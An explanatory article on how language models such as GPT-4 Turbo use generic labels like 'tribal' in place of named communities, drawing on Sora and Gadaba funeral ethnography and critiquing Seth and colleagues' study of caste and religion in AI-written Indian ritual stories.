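# Generic identity labels and missing cultural detail in stories written by language models

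## What a generic identity label is and what it leaves out

A generic identity label is a broad category word, such as "tribal" or "Native American", used where the writer could have named a particular community. Human writers have long used such labels in fiction, but they have drawn fresh attention because large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, now write stories that use them too. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) read stories about Indian rituals by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and found "tribal" stories that named no tribe.

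A story about a tribal funeral in Odisha, a state on India's east coast, might accurately include drums, a pyre, a buffalo and a memorial stone. Two peoples of Odisha, the Sora and the Gadaba, have traditionally had all four at their funerals. But the Sora rites bring the dead person home, while the Gadaba rites send the dead away inside buffaloes, which people in other villages eat.

### Two funerals

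The anthropologist Piers Vitebsky lived among the Sora for about 15 months in the 1970s. His *Dialogues with the dead* (1982) describes a funeral that takes years. On the day after the ashes of the pyre have cooled, a shaman goes into trance, the dead person speaks through her, and the relatives spend five hours or more asking what caused the death. The answer often includes an accusation of sorcery against someone living. Days, weeks or months later, the relatives hold the *guar*, the planting of a memorial stone, with another long interrogation.

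A man who brings a buffalo to the *guar*, or stone-planting, declares his relationship to the deceased. A direct heir provides the stone and takes on the dead man's property, his debts and the right to give his name to a future baby. A more distant member of the lineage brings a buffalo "out of pity" and inherits only if the direct line dies out. In-laws dance their buffalo into the village and normally have no claim at all. Vitebsky was present when mourners caught an unwanted suitor preparing to kill a buffalo on the edge of the proceedings, because acting as a son-in-law would have strengthened his claim to the dead man's daughter. A married woman must have two stone-plantings, normally one from her husband's lineage and one from the lineage of her birth. Many years later, the dead person completes the cycle by passing on his or her name to a baby among the descendants.

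The Gadaba hold their final death ritual, the *go'ter*, about once a generation, for all the dead whose spirits have gathered on the outskirts of the village since the last one. Berger explains in *‘Who Are You, Brother and Sister?’* that the hosts transfer each spirit into a living buffalo by feeding it a special meal of rice. Women mourn the buffaloes and keep feeding them for days. The families then dress the buffaloes and tie on things that suit each dead person, such as an umbrella, tobacco, or schoolbooks. Ritual "brothers" from outside lead the animals off, eat them over the following weeks, and leave stone slabs in exchange.

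At the *go'ter* that Berger followed in the village of Ponosguda in February 2001, the hosts gave away thirteen buffaloes, seven to one partner group and three each to two others. One of the hosts was careful to announce that they had no outstanding debts or credit. But a man who stood as mother's brother to the most prominent of the dead had insisted, against the hosts' wishes, on bringing an extra buffalo. At the end he refused the hosts' beer and brass because he thought there was too little brass.

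Each of these could almost serve as a plot. In a Sora story, the dead man can accuse his family and the family can argue back, and in a Gadaba story, two villages can fall out over how many buffaloes one owes the other. A writer given only the word "tribal" doesn't know whether the dead speak, who has to attend, what the guests bring and take home, how long the rites last, or where the dead person ends up.

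Even a group's name can leave out which subgroup or period a story describes. "Gadaba" covers two groups, and only the senior one, which Berger studied, speaks the Gutob language. In *This Spiritual Tradition Could Be the Most Poetic Bereavement Therapy Ever Documented*, a Scientific American essay for general readers, Vitebsky reports that the Sora have largely forgotten the old rites, and that almost all the Sora who died during the COVID pandemic had a Christian or Hindu funeral. A story set in 2026 that sends every Sora mourner to a shaman would therefore be decades out of date, even though it names the group correctly.

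### A legal word and a disputed one

In India, "tribal" is partly an administrative term. The government sorts citizens into four groups for its affirmative action programmes. Scheduled Castes (SC) are mostly Dalits, whom the caste order placed at the bottom. Scheduled Tribes (ST) are communities outside the caste system. Other Backward Classes (OBC) are middle castes that remain at a disadvantage. Everyone else falls under General Castes. Seth and colleagues put the SC share of the population at 25 percent, ST at 9 and OBC at 35. These add up to 69 percent, but the same paper elsewhere gives a combined share of 64 percent, so the figures are approximate.

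Scheduled Tribes (ST) are a small share of India's population, but *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 730 recognised tribes nationally. Its own test of bias in language models covers only the 19 most prominent. Odisha alone recognises 62 tribes, whose members make up about 22 percent of the state's population. So "a tribal family in Odisha" could belong to any of 62 peoples, including the Sora and the Gadaba.

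People have long argued over whether "tribal" describes anything beyond the list. Vitebsky puts the word in quotation marks when he introduces the Sora. He recounts that Louis Dumont, the French anthropologist of caste, declared in one review that the Sora were not Hindus and then asked how anyone could regard their religion as wholly alien to Hinduism. Vitebsky himself thinks the Sora knew Hindu values perfectly well and considered them more suitable for other people. They called themselves *adivasi*, "aboriginal", and also "Indu". A writer who uses "tribal" to mean "not Hindu" takes a side in this dispute, very likely without noticing.

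Treating these peoples as one group did not start with software. Every year the Odisha government invites its "62 tribal groups" to a fair in the state capital to dance, present food and put up "traditional" huts. Indian Tribal Heritage's *State sponsored tribal festivals* summarises Stefano Beggiora's study of a Sora funeral dance performed there. The dance renews an alliance between the living and the dead, and it is changing rapidly now that people perform it on a stage.

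The label "Native American" covers both the Hopi, who farm maize in the Arizona desert, and the Tlingit, who fish for salmon on the coast of Alaska. A story about "a Native American village" has to leave out the maize or the salmon, or mix them. In *Writing and Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property in an AI World*, published by the Australian Society of Authors, Gul (2026) tells writers that they must consider protocols for Indigenous cultural material, and treats this as an important part of the writing process. These protocols usually involve asking the people concerned, and a writer who describes characters only as "Aboriginal" has not yet identified which people to ask.

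A generic label is sometimes the right word because it fits the situation or the speaker. A story about a university place reserved for Scheduled Tribes needs the legal category, and a story about a march or market that brings a dozen peoples together needs a word for all of them. Dialogue should also match how the character would speak. A clerk from the plains posted to the Sora hills might well say "tribals" and not know the difference between one village and the next. The Sora have their own broad word, *raji*, for outsiders who are caste Hindus of higher status, and a Sora character might use it where a character from the plains would name the caste. A generic label is a fault when the narrator is supposed to know the place but uses nothing more specific.

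### Four faults that are easy to confuse

Someone who objects to a "tribal" story may be objecting to any of four things, and the remedies differ.

Stories may omit a group altogether. If a hundred funeral stories set in Odisha contain no Scheduled Tribe family, something has gone wrong, but only a count will reveal it because no single story is at fault. Stories may also include a group only under a generic label, as in the Odisha example. Counting stories by legal category can then mislead, because every "tribal" funeral will count as a success for the Scheduled Tribes.

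Stereotyping is a separate matter, since a stereotype can sit under a perfectly specific name. Nawale and colleagues define stereotypes as oversimplified and inaccurate generalisations about a group, and they include flattering ones, such as Bengalis as artists. A story whose Sora mourners are all serene, because their people live close to nature, would name the community correctly and still be a stereotype. (It would also be a poor guide to the Sora. In one dialogue in Scientific American, a girl dead of leprosy reproaches her mother for having called her "Leper-Girl".)

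The last fault is factual error, such as giving the Sora a *go'ter*. Generic naming protects a writer against this fault, because a story about an unnamed tribe with an unnamed ritual contains very little that anyone could check. A writer or model that starts supplying names may therefore become less vague but make more errors.

Researchers often discuss the first two faults together as cultural erasure. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) takes this term from media studies and divides erasure into omission, where a culture does not appear, and simplification, where it appears in only one dimension. Generic naming is closest to simplification, and so are many stereotypes, which is one reason the two faults are hard to tell apart.

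Two experiments used cities as stand-ins for cultures. In the first, a language model wrote 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and crowdworkers marked the themes in each. Nine of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture least were in Africa or Asia. In the second, researchers asked applications built on a language model questions of the form "I like art. Which city should I visit?" and collected 280 answers. Eight regions, including Central, Eastern and Western Africa, never came up. London was the only Northern European city named, and it appeared in 28 percent of the answers.

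The London result is only a rough guide here because it concerns cities and travel tips rather than peoples and stories. It is still a useful warning, because London is a specific name. If a model answered every request for a tribal story from Odisha with a Sora story, it would pass any check for generic labels but leave out the other 61 peoples.

### How much fiction, and why no two stories match

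The best public evidence on how often people ask chatbots for fiction comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined 573,453 English-language conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when the available models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They classed 195,271 of them, or 34 percent, as involving fiction, which they defined to include roleplay, fan fiction and erotica.

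A few heavy users inflate that figure. Two percent of the fiction users produced more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations, and counting only one conversation per user lowers the share to 7.1 percent. WildChat users are also not a representative sample of ChatGPT users. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) uses a later, larger release of WildChat, counts only story requests, and reports that they make up 10.8 percent of the prompts it classified. About a tenth seems a fair guess for fiction's share of ordinary use, though a small number of people ask for far more.

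It is harder to say how many of those requests leave the choice of a people to the model. About half of the fiction that Gupta and colleagues found was fan fiction, where the characters often already have names and backgrounds. They also note that real users tend to write long, detailed prompts, while researchers mostly test models with short ones. A short prompt leaves more for the model to fill in, so these tests probably show more of the model's habits than a typical user would see.

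A model fills in those gaps one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose that after "The old man had lived all his life in a" the word "tribal" has a probability of 30 percent and "Sora" 1 percent. If the model continued from those words a hundred times, about thirty stories would have a tribal village and one a Sora village. Because each choice affects the ones after it, the Sora story would also be more likely to include a *guar*.

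If earlier stories remain in the chat, they become part of the prompt and shift the probabilities again. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) reports early results from a study of complete AI-written novels, in which the same model produced markedly different fiction depending on the means of access, the prompting and the workflow. A single "tribal" story is therefore weak evidence about a model, and measuring its habits requires running the same request many times and counting the results.

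## The study that found "tribal" stories without named tribes

Seth and colleagues ran this kind of test on GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. They had it write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in India, then checked by hand which castes and religions appeared. They chose these rituals because a wedding or funeral in India usually shows the family's religion and caste.

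The study mainly compares the families in the stories with each state's population. The observation that "tribal" stories named no tribes is incidental and takes up only a few sentences.

### Seventy-two batches of a hundred stories

The researchers combined two categories of prompt, three rituals, four states and three types of prompt, and collected 100 stories for each of the 72 combinations. The states were Uttar Pradesh in the north, Tamil Nadu in the south, Odisha in the east and Rajasthan in the west.

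The first category of prompt was a request for a 500-word story about the ritual in that state. The second added "mentioning the caste of the main participants, if and where relevant". All the figures for religion come from the 3,600 stories written in response to the first category, and all the figures for caste come from 3,600 different stories written in response to the second.

Within each category, each baseline request started a new conversation, so the model could not see its earlier stories. The two diversity prompts included the earlier stories and then asked for "another story" or "a different story". With stories of 500 words each, the hundredth request would have contained almost 50,000 words of earlier stories.

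Seth and colleagues considered more direct wording, such as asking for a story with another religion or caste as the backdrop. They rejected it because a model trained to follow instructions would comply, and they wanted to know what it would do without being told. They also considered listing things the model could vary, but the order of such a list affects the model's output, and they couldn't code enough stories by hand to test every order. They left the temperature at its default of 1, so the software sampled from the model's probabilities without sharpening or flattening them.

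The coding took three rounds. In the first, the coders noted the rituals, gods, texts and places of worship in the religion stories, and the caste names in the caste stories. In the second, they sorted these notes into categories. For example, they classified a story as Hindu if it mentioned Vedic chants or a Hindu god, and as Muslim if it mentioned a mosque. About 8 percent of the religion stories had no clear religion, and the coders generally left them out. For the caste stories, they looked up each caste name in central and state government records and assigned it to the General Castes, OBC, SC or ST. In the third round, they searched the web for any caste name missing from the records, and if they found nothing close, they labelled it a hallucination.

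An appendix to the preprint gives examples. One story was about the Dhobi, a caste of washermen, and was easy to code because Uttar Pradesh lists them as a Scheduled Caste. Another was about the "Dashkumar caste" of Bijnor district, which the coders could find neither on a list nor on the web. A third described a "Saathiya ceremony" on the sixth day after a birth. The coders marked the religion as uncertain because they couldn't trace the ceremony and the family prayed only to unspecified "Gods".

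### Mostly General Castes, until someone asks again

With the baseline prompt, General Castes dominated the stories. Seth and colleagues report that in birth stories from Uttar Pradesh, the General Caste share was 54 percentage points above the group's share of the population. The smallest gap for births was 34 points, in Odisha. Their charts show gaps one or two points larger. For death stories, the gap ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh.

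The wording followed the same pattern. The caste names that most distinguished baseline death stories were all General Castes in their states, such as Rajput in Rajasthan and Khandayat in Odisha. These stories also used words like "respected" and "revered" more often than the diversity stories did. Baseline stories described weddings as "opulent" and "regal".

The diversity prompts changed the mix of castes a great deal in some batches and hardly at all in others. In Rajasthan's birth stories, the General Caste share fell from 70 percent to 16 when the researchers asked for "another" story, well below the group's 27 percent share of the population. Asking for "a different" story brought it to 27 percent. In Uttar Pradesh, where General Castes make up 20 percent of the population by the study's figures, the same two requests lowered their share of the birth stories only slightly, from 76 percent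 to 73 and 65 respectively. But each request cut their share of the death stories from 77 percent to 23.

It is hard to see why the same sentence would work for funerals but fail for births in the same state, though chance may be part of the explanation. The baseline stories are independent of each other, but each diversity story depends on the ones before it, so a potter's funeral early in the sequence could influence the ninety or so that follow. The researchers used a chi-squared test, which measures how surprising the observed shares would be if the stories were random draws from the population. The test treats all 100 stories as independent, which makes the diversity results look more certain than they are. Running each sequence several times would show how much of the change from 77 to 23 comes from the wording.

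The researchers also did not correct for running many tests, on the grounds that they compared each batch with the population only once. This doesn't justify skipping the correction, because false alarms accumulate with the number of tests, even when each test uses different stories. The caste charts alone contain 144 comparisons, and at the 5 percent level about seven would look significant by chance alone. Most of the baseline gaps for General Castes are far too big for this to matter, but it is a reason to ignore the small ones.

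The religious mix of the stories hardly changed in three of the states. Tamil Nadu's stories were at least 99 percent Hindu in every batch. Muslims are 19 percent of Uttar Pradesh's population, but its stories were never more than 5 percent Muslim. Seth and colleagues doubt that a shortage of text about Muslims explains this, and suspect that the model exaggerates whatever is most common in its training data.

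### How Odisha's funerals became "tribal"

Odisha was the exception, and the table gives the percentages for its stories. The religion columns are based on different stories from the Scheduled Tribe column.

| Odisha stories | Hindu | Other religions | Scheduled Tribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, baseline | 83 | 17 | 16 |
| Death, "another" | 46 | 54 | 32 |
| Death, "a different" | 3 | 97 | 70 |
| Birth, baseline | 100 | 0 | 10 |
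| Birth, "another" | 79 | 21 | 13 |
| Birth, "a different" | 85 | 15 | 8 |
| Wedding, baseline | 97 | 3 | 2 |
| Wedding, "another" | 90 | 10 | 8 |
| Wedding, "a different" | 94 | 6 | 4 |
| State population | 94 | 4 | 22 |

GPT-4 Turbo usually wrote about a Hindu cremation when asked once for a story about a death ritual in Odisha. Typical words in the baseline caste stories were "ashes", "Ganga" (the Ganges) and "moksha" (release from the cycle of rebirth). When the researchers asked for "another" story, just over half the stories featured a religion other than Hinduism or Islam, and nearly all did when they asked for "a different" one.

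Many of the "Other" stories had phrases like "a tribal ritual" or "a ritual integral to the tribal culture", although "Other" could also mean Christian, Sikh, Buddhist or Jain. Their typical words were about music and dance rather than ashes and the Ganges. On a close reading, Seth and colleagues found that the stories portrayed death as a "celebratory, naturalistic event" and used the word "tribal" without naming any tribe.

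(Scheduled Tribe funerals in Odisha do involve music and dancing, so the model wasn't making that up. But it would be odd to call the Sora's long interrogations of the dead a celebration.)

In the "different" batch, each prompt contained the earlier stories, almost all of them already "tribal" or close to it, and asked for something different. The model then wrote another story of the same kind. Asking for variety therefore produced less religious variety than not asking, with 97 percent of the stories in one category compared with 83 percent at baseline. The stories could still have differed in other ways, such as by describing a Sora funeral and then a Gadaba one, but if none of them names a people, a reader can't tell.

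The shift also occurred almost entirely in funeral stories. Weddings in Odisha stayed at least 90 percent Hindu whatever the researchers asked for, and Scheduled Tribes never reached a tenth of the wedding stories, though they are more than a fifth of the state's population. Seth and colleagues suggest that Odisha stands out because it has the largest tribal share of the four states, at 22 percent against 13 percent in Rajasthan and 1 percent in each of the other two. This explanation needs more investigation, as they say, because the size of the tribal population can't explain why funerals changed so much more than weddings in the same state. Rajasthan fits the explanation only in part. The Scheduled Tribe share of its death stories rose from 3 percent to 25 and 22 percent, but only in the stories that had to mention caste. In the stories that had to mention religion, its funerals remained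 at least 91 percent Hindu.

In the population row, Scheduled Tribes make up 22 percent of Odisha, but non-Hindus make up only 6 percent. Even if every non-Hindu belonged to a tribe, the census must have recorded at least 16 of those 22 points as Hindu. Most Scheduled Tribe families in Odisha are therefore officially Hindu, whatever funeral rites they practise. The coding scheme assigned each religion story to one religion and put tribal rites under "other", so a story could not count as both tribal and Hindu. Vitebsky's account of the Sora suggests that the two are much harder to separate, so the fall from 83 percent Hindu to 3 percent probably overstates how much the stories changed.

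### A finding without a count

Seth and colleagues don't report how many stories said "tribal" without naming a tribe. The coders classed roughly 150 death stories from the two diversity batches as "other". Seth and colleagues describe "many" of these as explicitly tribal in the results section, and state without qualification in the discussion that the stories name no tribes. The appendices, which list the prompts, the typical words and four sample stories, don't give a count either. All four samples are from Uttar Pradesh, so the paper includes no complete "tribal" story from Odisha.

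The coding method helps explain the gap. For the religion stories, the coders recorded rituals, gods, texts and places of worship. They had no reason to record community names, so they had no count of them to report.

The word analysis can't supply one. To find the words that distinguish two sets of stories, the researchers used a method called log-odds with a Dirichlet prior. Suppose a word occurs $f_i$ times among the $n_i$ words of one set and $f_j$ times among the $n_j$ words of the other, and $\alpha$ times among the $\alpha_0$ words of all the stories together. The difference between the sets is

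$$\delta=\log\frac{f_i+\alpha}{n_i+\alpha_0-(f_i+\alpha)}-\log\frac{f_j+\alpha}{n_j+\alpha_0-(f_j+\alpha)}$$

and dividing it by $\sqrt{1/(f_i+\alpha)+1/(f_j+\alpha)}$ gives a score. Adding the overall counts stops very rare words from dominating the results.

In a made-up example, "dance" occurs 60 times in one set of 50,000 words and 5 times in another set of the same size. The score is about 3.9, high enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the score would be the same whether sixty stories used the word once each or six stories used it ten times each. A high score for "tribal" would have the same weakness, and it wouldn't show whether "Sora" or "Gadaba" appeared in the next sentence.

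In the preprint, Seth and colleagues wrote that both the "others" and the ST stories used only the generic term. The version published in October 2025 drops "and ST", which limits the claim to the religion stories, where the model was never asked who the family were. A model that writes "a tribal ritual" when asked for a death ritual might still name a tribe, such as the Sora, when asked to mention caste.

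To class a story as ST, the coders were supposed to find the name of its community in government records, and "tribal" on its own isn't a name. The 70 percent in the table could therefore mean that GPT-4 Turbo named real tribes in most of its "different" caste stories from Odisha, or that it wrote only "tribal" and the coders accepted that.

The observation is still good evidence that the generic label was common in GPT-4 Turbo's stories about funerals in Odisha. The researchers read the stories, and most of them grew up in India or spent much of their lives there, so they are unlikely to have missed a long list of tribal names. But the observation doesn't show what percentage of the stories used the label, or whether it was common in stories about other rituals and states. The published paper links to the data and codebook, so someone could search the stories for "tribal" and for the names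 of Odisha's 62 recognised tribes, probably in an afternoon.

### Castes and rituals that nobody could find

The study does report numbers for invented names. Caste names that the coders couldn't trace appeared in 18.2 percent of cases in Odisha, 4.9 percent in Tamil Nadu, 2.8 percent in Rajasthan and 2.4 percent in Uttar Pradesh. If these are shares of the 900 caste stories for each state, they equal about 164, 44, 25 and 22 stories. Invented ritual names appeared in 96 stories from Odisha, 32 from Tamil Nadu, 61 from Rajasthan and 26 from Uttar Pradesh.

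Seth and colleagues conclude from Odisha's high rates and the unnamed tribes that attempts to draw out diversity can lead to stereotyping, flattening and factual errors. The rates don't quite support this, because they pool all three types of prompt. Showing that asking for variety causes invention would require comparing Odisha's rate for the baseline prompt with its rate for the diversity prompts. If GPT-4 Turbo invented 18 percent of castes in Odisha even with the baseline prompt, the problem would be how the model writes about Odisha, not the request for variety. Inventing a detail is also a different failure from omitting one, though a single story can contain both, such as one about an unnamed tribe with a made-up ritual.

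In the earlier table, the shares for the four caste groups in Odisha's birth and death stories add up to 100 or 101 percent, which leaves no room for the invented castes, since they belong to no group. Presumably the researchers left out stories with invented castes when they calculated the shares, or some stories mentioned both a real caste and an invented one. If they left those stories out, the 70 percent for Scheduled Tribes would be a share of only the stories whose caste the coders could place.

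A failed search is also weaker evidence than the word "hallucination" suggests. In 2011, India's Socio-Economic and Caste Census tried to record everyone's caste and let people answer in their own words. This produced several hundred thousand different entries, including spelling variants, surnames, clans, sects and occupations, according to Chandramouli (2026) in *Before and after popping the caste question in Census*. Chandramouli, who was India's census commissioner at the time, reports that officials found the entries exceptionally difficult to sort out. The central and state lists of backward classes don't fully agree with each other either.

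The lists also change. OrissaPOST reported that the state cabinet added 22 communities to Odisha's list of backward classes in 2023, bringing the total to 231. In its notification that March, the Government of Odisha (2023) admitted castes "along with their synonyms including sub-castes". A coder with an older copy of the list, or only one of several spellings, could miss a real community. General Castes are the ones outside the protected categories, so a coder would depend heavily on the web search to identify a small one.

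Seth and colleagues accept that records of minority castes and religions are often poor, even in government sources, but expect any coding errors to be negligible. That seems reasonable for Uttar Pradesh. It is harder to accept for Odisha, which has many small, little-documented communities. A model would be most likely to invent names in such a state, but a web search would also be most likely to miss real ones. Running the same search on a sample of real small communities from Odisha could help separate the two explanations. The 18.2 percent figure would be roughly right if the search missed 2 percent of them, but very unreliable if it missed 15 percent.

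The "Dashkumar" story, at least, looks invented. It is set in Uttar Pradesh, where the records are better, and apart from a vague "blend of unique traditions", its details are ordinary, such as a son washing his father's body with water from the Ganges.

### Population figures that the census doesn't have

Whether a caste group has too many or too few stories depends on its share of the population. Seth and colleagues write that they took the figures for OBC, SC and ST from the 2011 census, and their references include the 2011 caste survey. Neither can be the source of the OBC figures, because the census has counted only Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes since 1951, and the government never released the caste results of the 2011 survey. According to New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, the last full caste figures date from 1931.

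The study's OBC share for Odisha, 46 percent, matches a 2023 survey by the state's backward classes commission and probably comes from it, directly or indirectly. According to Interview Times' *Odisha finds 46% of state population under OBC category*, the commission counted people from 211 backward classes and divided the total by the 2011 population. But OrissaPOST put backward classes at about 54 percent of the state.

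The difference affects some of the results. In Odisha's wedding stories, both diversity prompts produced an OBC share of 54 percent. The study marks this as a highly significant excess over a population share of 46 percent, but it would match a population share of 54 percent. With the higher OBC figure, the General Caste share of the population would also fall from 15 percent to 7, and the baseline bias towards General Castes would be even larger than the study reports.

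The figures for Uttar Pradesh have a different problem, since they add up to only 91 percent. The study puts OBCs at 50 percent there and 70 percent in Tamil Nadu. An official survey in 2019, reported by Deccan Herald, put them at 56.3 and 67.7 percent of rural households. Rural households aren't the whole population, so this is only a rough check, but the study's figure for Tamil Nadu looks about right and its figure for Uttar Pradesh may be somewhat low.

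The main baseline result still clearly holds. The census does count SC and ST, which together make up 21 percent of Uttar Pradesh on the study's figures. For General Castes' 76 percent share of the birth stories to match their share of the population, OBCs would have to be 3 percent of the state, and no plausible estimate is close to that. The Scheduled Tribe comparisons also hold, because they don't depend on the OBC figure. The results in doubt are those where a diversity prompt brought General Castes or OBCs to within about ten points of their population share.

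The 2027 census will provide better figures because it is the first since independence to ask about every caste. Most of the door-to-door count is scheduled for 25 January to 28 February 2027, but it starts on 1 December 2026 in Uttar Pradesh and three other states with upcoming elections (Ranjan, 2026, *Census 2027*).

### Newer models

Seth and colleagues tested only GPT-4 Turbo, and only in English. They expect other models to behave similarly because most learn from much the same web text, though they acknowledge that they have no evidence from other models. No one appears to have repeated the study on a model from 2025 or 2026.

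The closest newer evidence concerns caste and jobs. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 often completed sentences such as "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit", and overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin" when asked who is clever. Across thousands of prompts, it repeatedly gave engineers, professors and heads of laboratories a few upper-caste surnames, including Sharma and Iyer. So at least one model released after GPT-4 Turbo still showed a preference for dominant castes. But asking a model to complete a sentence makes a stereotyped answer very likely, and a test of surnames and occupations can't show whether the same model would name a tribe in a funeral story.

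Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, also looked at occupations, across all of India's districts. They too found a bias in how the models represent people from marginalised castes, which fits the baseline stories from GPT-4 Turbo.

The fairness benchmark by Nawale and colleagues includes tribes and is much larger, with 20,000 scenario templates. But the researchers put the group's name into each scenario, so the benchmark can't test whether a model would omit it. Testing a current model for unnamed tribes would require returning to open story requests. The Odisha death stories alone would take 600 requests, and someone would have to record the name of every community that appears.

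## Changing the identity word while the story stays the same

In label substitution, a model changes the identity word from one story to the next but keeps the plot, setting and customs nearly the same. For example, it could name the Sora in one story and the Gadaba in another, but give both the same funeral with the same drums and the same wise grandmother. Even a complete list of the communities named in the stories could miss this problem, and someone who reads only one of the stories cannot notice it.

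Seth and colleagues found most of GPT-4 Turbo's stories formulaic, and suspected that it was swapping identity labels rather than writing culturally informed stories. As evidence, they pointed to the surprising number of marriages between castes in the stories.

### Mixed couples in the wedding stories

Mixed-caste couples were considerably more common in GPT-4 Turbo's stories than in real life, in all four states and with all three types of prompt. The diversity prompts produced even more of them than the baseline did. Many Indian families still treat marriage across caste lines as taboo, and Seth and colleagues had not expected the model to write about it much.

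Seth and colleagues suggest that the model may choose the bride's caste and the groom's caste separately, as if drawing two slips from a hat. If group $i$ supplies a share $p_i$ of the partners, a person from that group marries outside it with probability $1-p_i$, and the share of mixed couples is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

Suppose 50 percent of partners are from General Castes, 30 percent from OBCs and 20 percent from Scheduled Castes. If they were paired at random, 62 percent of couples would be mixed (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.62). The real share is far lower because families consider caste when they arrange a match. A model that reached 62 percent with these shares would be assigning castes without regard to who was marrying whom, as one would expect if caste were only a label in its stories.

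The researchers left out Scheduled Tribes and counted a couple as mixed only if the partners came from different groups among the other three. They took each $p_i$ from the state's population. With these figures, the formula predicts about 57 percent for Odisha and 59 percent for Uttar Pradesh. They report that the rates in the stories largely fit the predictions.

But the population's caste shares are the wrong ones to use, because the castes in GPT-4 Turbo's stories don't follow them. Seth and colleagues concede in a footnote that the model very likely draws from a distribution closer to its training data, and say they used the population because they had no good information about that data. They didn't need that information, because they could have counted the brides and grooms of each caste in the stories.

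The choice makes a big difference. Suppose the partners in the stories are 85 percent General Castes, 10 percent OBC and 5 percent SC. If the model picked each partner's caste independently, 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 26.5 percent of couples would be mixed. Compared with a prediction of 57 or 59 percent, that would look like a bias against mixed couples, even though the picks were independent.

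Shares this lopsided would also weaken the test. With only 15 percent of partners from outside the General Castes, at most 30 percent of couples could be mixed. The test could still detect a model that mostly paired characters within the same caste group, but it could barely distinguish a model that paired them without regard to caste from one that favored mixed couples.

The study's charts don't give the right shares, because they show the percentage of stories in which each group appears, and a couple from two groups counts towards both. Someone would have to count the partners in the stories, preferably with brides and grooms separate in case the brides tend to come from higher castes. If the shares are $b_i$ for brides and $g_i$ for grooms, and partners are drawn independently, the expected share of couples from two different groups is $1-\sum_i b_i g_i$. Using these counts would also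 avoid the uncertainty about the size of the OBC population. With the higher of the two OBC figures for Odisha, the population-based prediction for the state falls from 57 percent to about 47 percent.

Even with the right shares, a high rate of mixed couples could result from the plots the model tends to use. Two lovers whose families object and then relent are a stock plot in romance, and a mixed couple gives the families a reason to object. Words such as "barriers", "acceptance" and "inter-caste" were typical of the wedding stories that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in response to the diversity prompts. The request to mention caste where relevant may also have encouraged mixed couples, since caste is especially relevant to a wedding that crosses caste lines.

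If the families in a story quarrel about caste, changing the castes would ruin the plot. Such a story is close to the opposite of label substitution, but a set of stories like it could have exactly the same percentage of mixed couples as a set where only the labels were changed.

Looking at which groups marry each other should help show whether the model assigns castes independently or pairs characters to create dramatic obstacles. If 50 percent of characters are General, 30 percent OBC and 20 percent SC, independent draws would make 30 percent of all couples General–OBC, 20 percent General–SC and 12 percent OBC–SC. Pairing for drama would probably produce more General–SC couples than that, since the social distance between those groups is greatest. Another check is whether anyone in the story remarks on the match. If a Brahmin woman marries a man from the Dhobi caste of washermen and none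 of her relatives mentions it, the castes are probably just labels.

Seth and colleagues do say that themes of respect and acceptance were common in the stories about mixed couples, which is some evidence for the romance plot. Their three broad groups also leave some of these stories out of the mixed count. GPT-4 Turbo seemed to use "inter-caste" in the everyday Indian sense, for a marriage between any two castes, so a story about two General Caste families overcoming their differences would count as unmixed even if "inter-caste" was in the title. Overall, the wedding result is weak evidence of label substitution.

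Stories about mixed marriages are weak evidence that language models approve of them. *Sima AIunty* (2026), an audit of matchmaking by five families of models including GPT and Gemini, varied the caste and income in real matrimonial profiles. The models rated same-caste matches highest, on average up to 25 percent higher than inter-caste matches. They were rating things like social acceptance and marital stability, so the ratings may partly be predictions of how Indian families would react. A model that predicts trouble in an inter-caste marriage could well write about one because trouble makes a good story.

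### Blanking out the national words

A more direct test for label substitution is to remove the words that identify the group and see whether the stories are then alike. Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) did this for 193 nationalities in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*.

Templated localization is one way of fitting a story to a culture. The writer puts cultural markers, such as names, foods and places, into a story that is otherwise the same everywhere. In one example, a boy stops at a shop after sports practice, notices he has too much change and goes back to return it. The American version has Mark, baseball and a sandwich, and the Indian version has Biren, cricket and a samosa.

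In holistic localization, the culture also shapes the plot, setting and values. Biren might be a Mumbai driver who spends 45 minutes in traffic on a short ride, then turns back when he is almost home to return a bag his passenger left behind. The Sora and Gadaba funerals differ in this deeper way. If someone removed every name and special term from descriptions of the two, readers would still clearly see that one family spends hours questioning the dead and the other feeds rice to buffaloes.

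Templated localization is sometimes appropriate. A teacher who wants the same arithmetic problem for pupils in Pittsburgh and Bangalore needs to change only the names and the currency. Localization becomes label substitution when someone asks for a story from a particular culture and gets a generic one with different nouns.

Bhatt and colleagues took 35 story topics from earlier research and derived 90 more from surveys and theories of how values differ between cultures. For instance, a World Values Survey question about corruption became the topic "corruption". They then asked five models to write a children's story in English about each of the 125 topics for a child of each of 193 nationalities. They made each request five times, which produced 120,625 stories per model. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, all small or old by the standards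 of late 2026.

The next step was to score how closely each word was associated with each nationality. Bhatt and colleagues used normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), for which the standard formula is

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w,c)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}}{-\ln p(w,c)}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the share of all words in the text that are $w$, $p(c)$ is the share that are in stories for nationality $c$, and $p(w,c)$ is the share that are both. The score is 0 if the word is as common in that nationality's stories as in the rest, positive if it is more common, and −1 if it never appears there.

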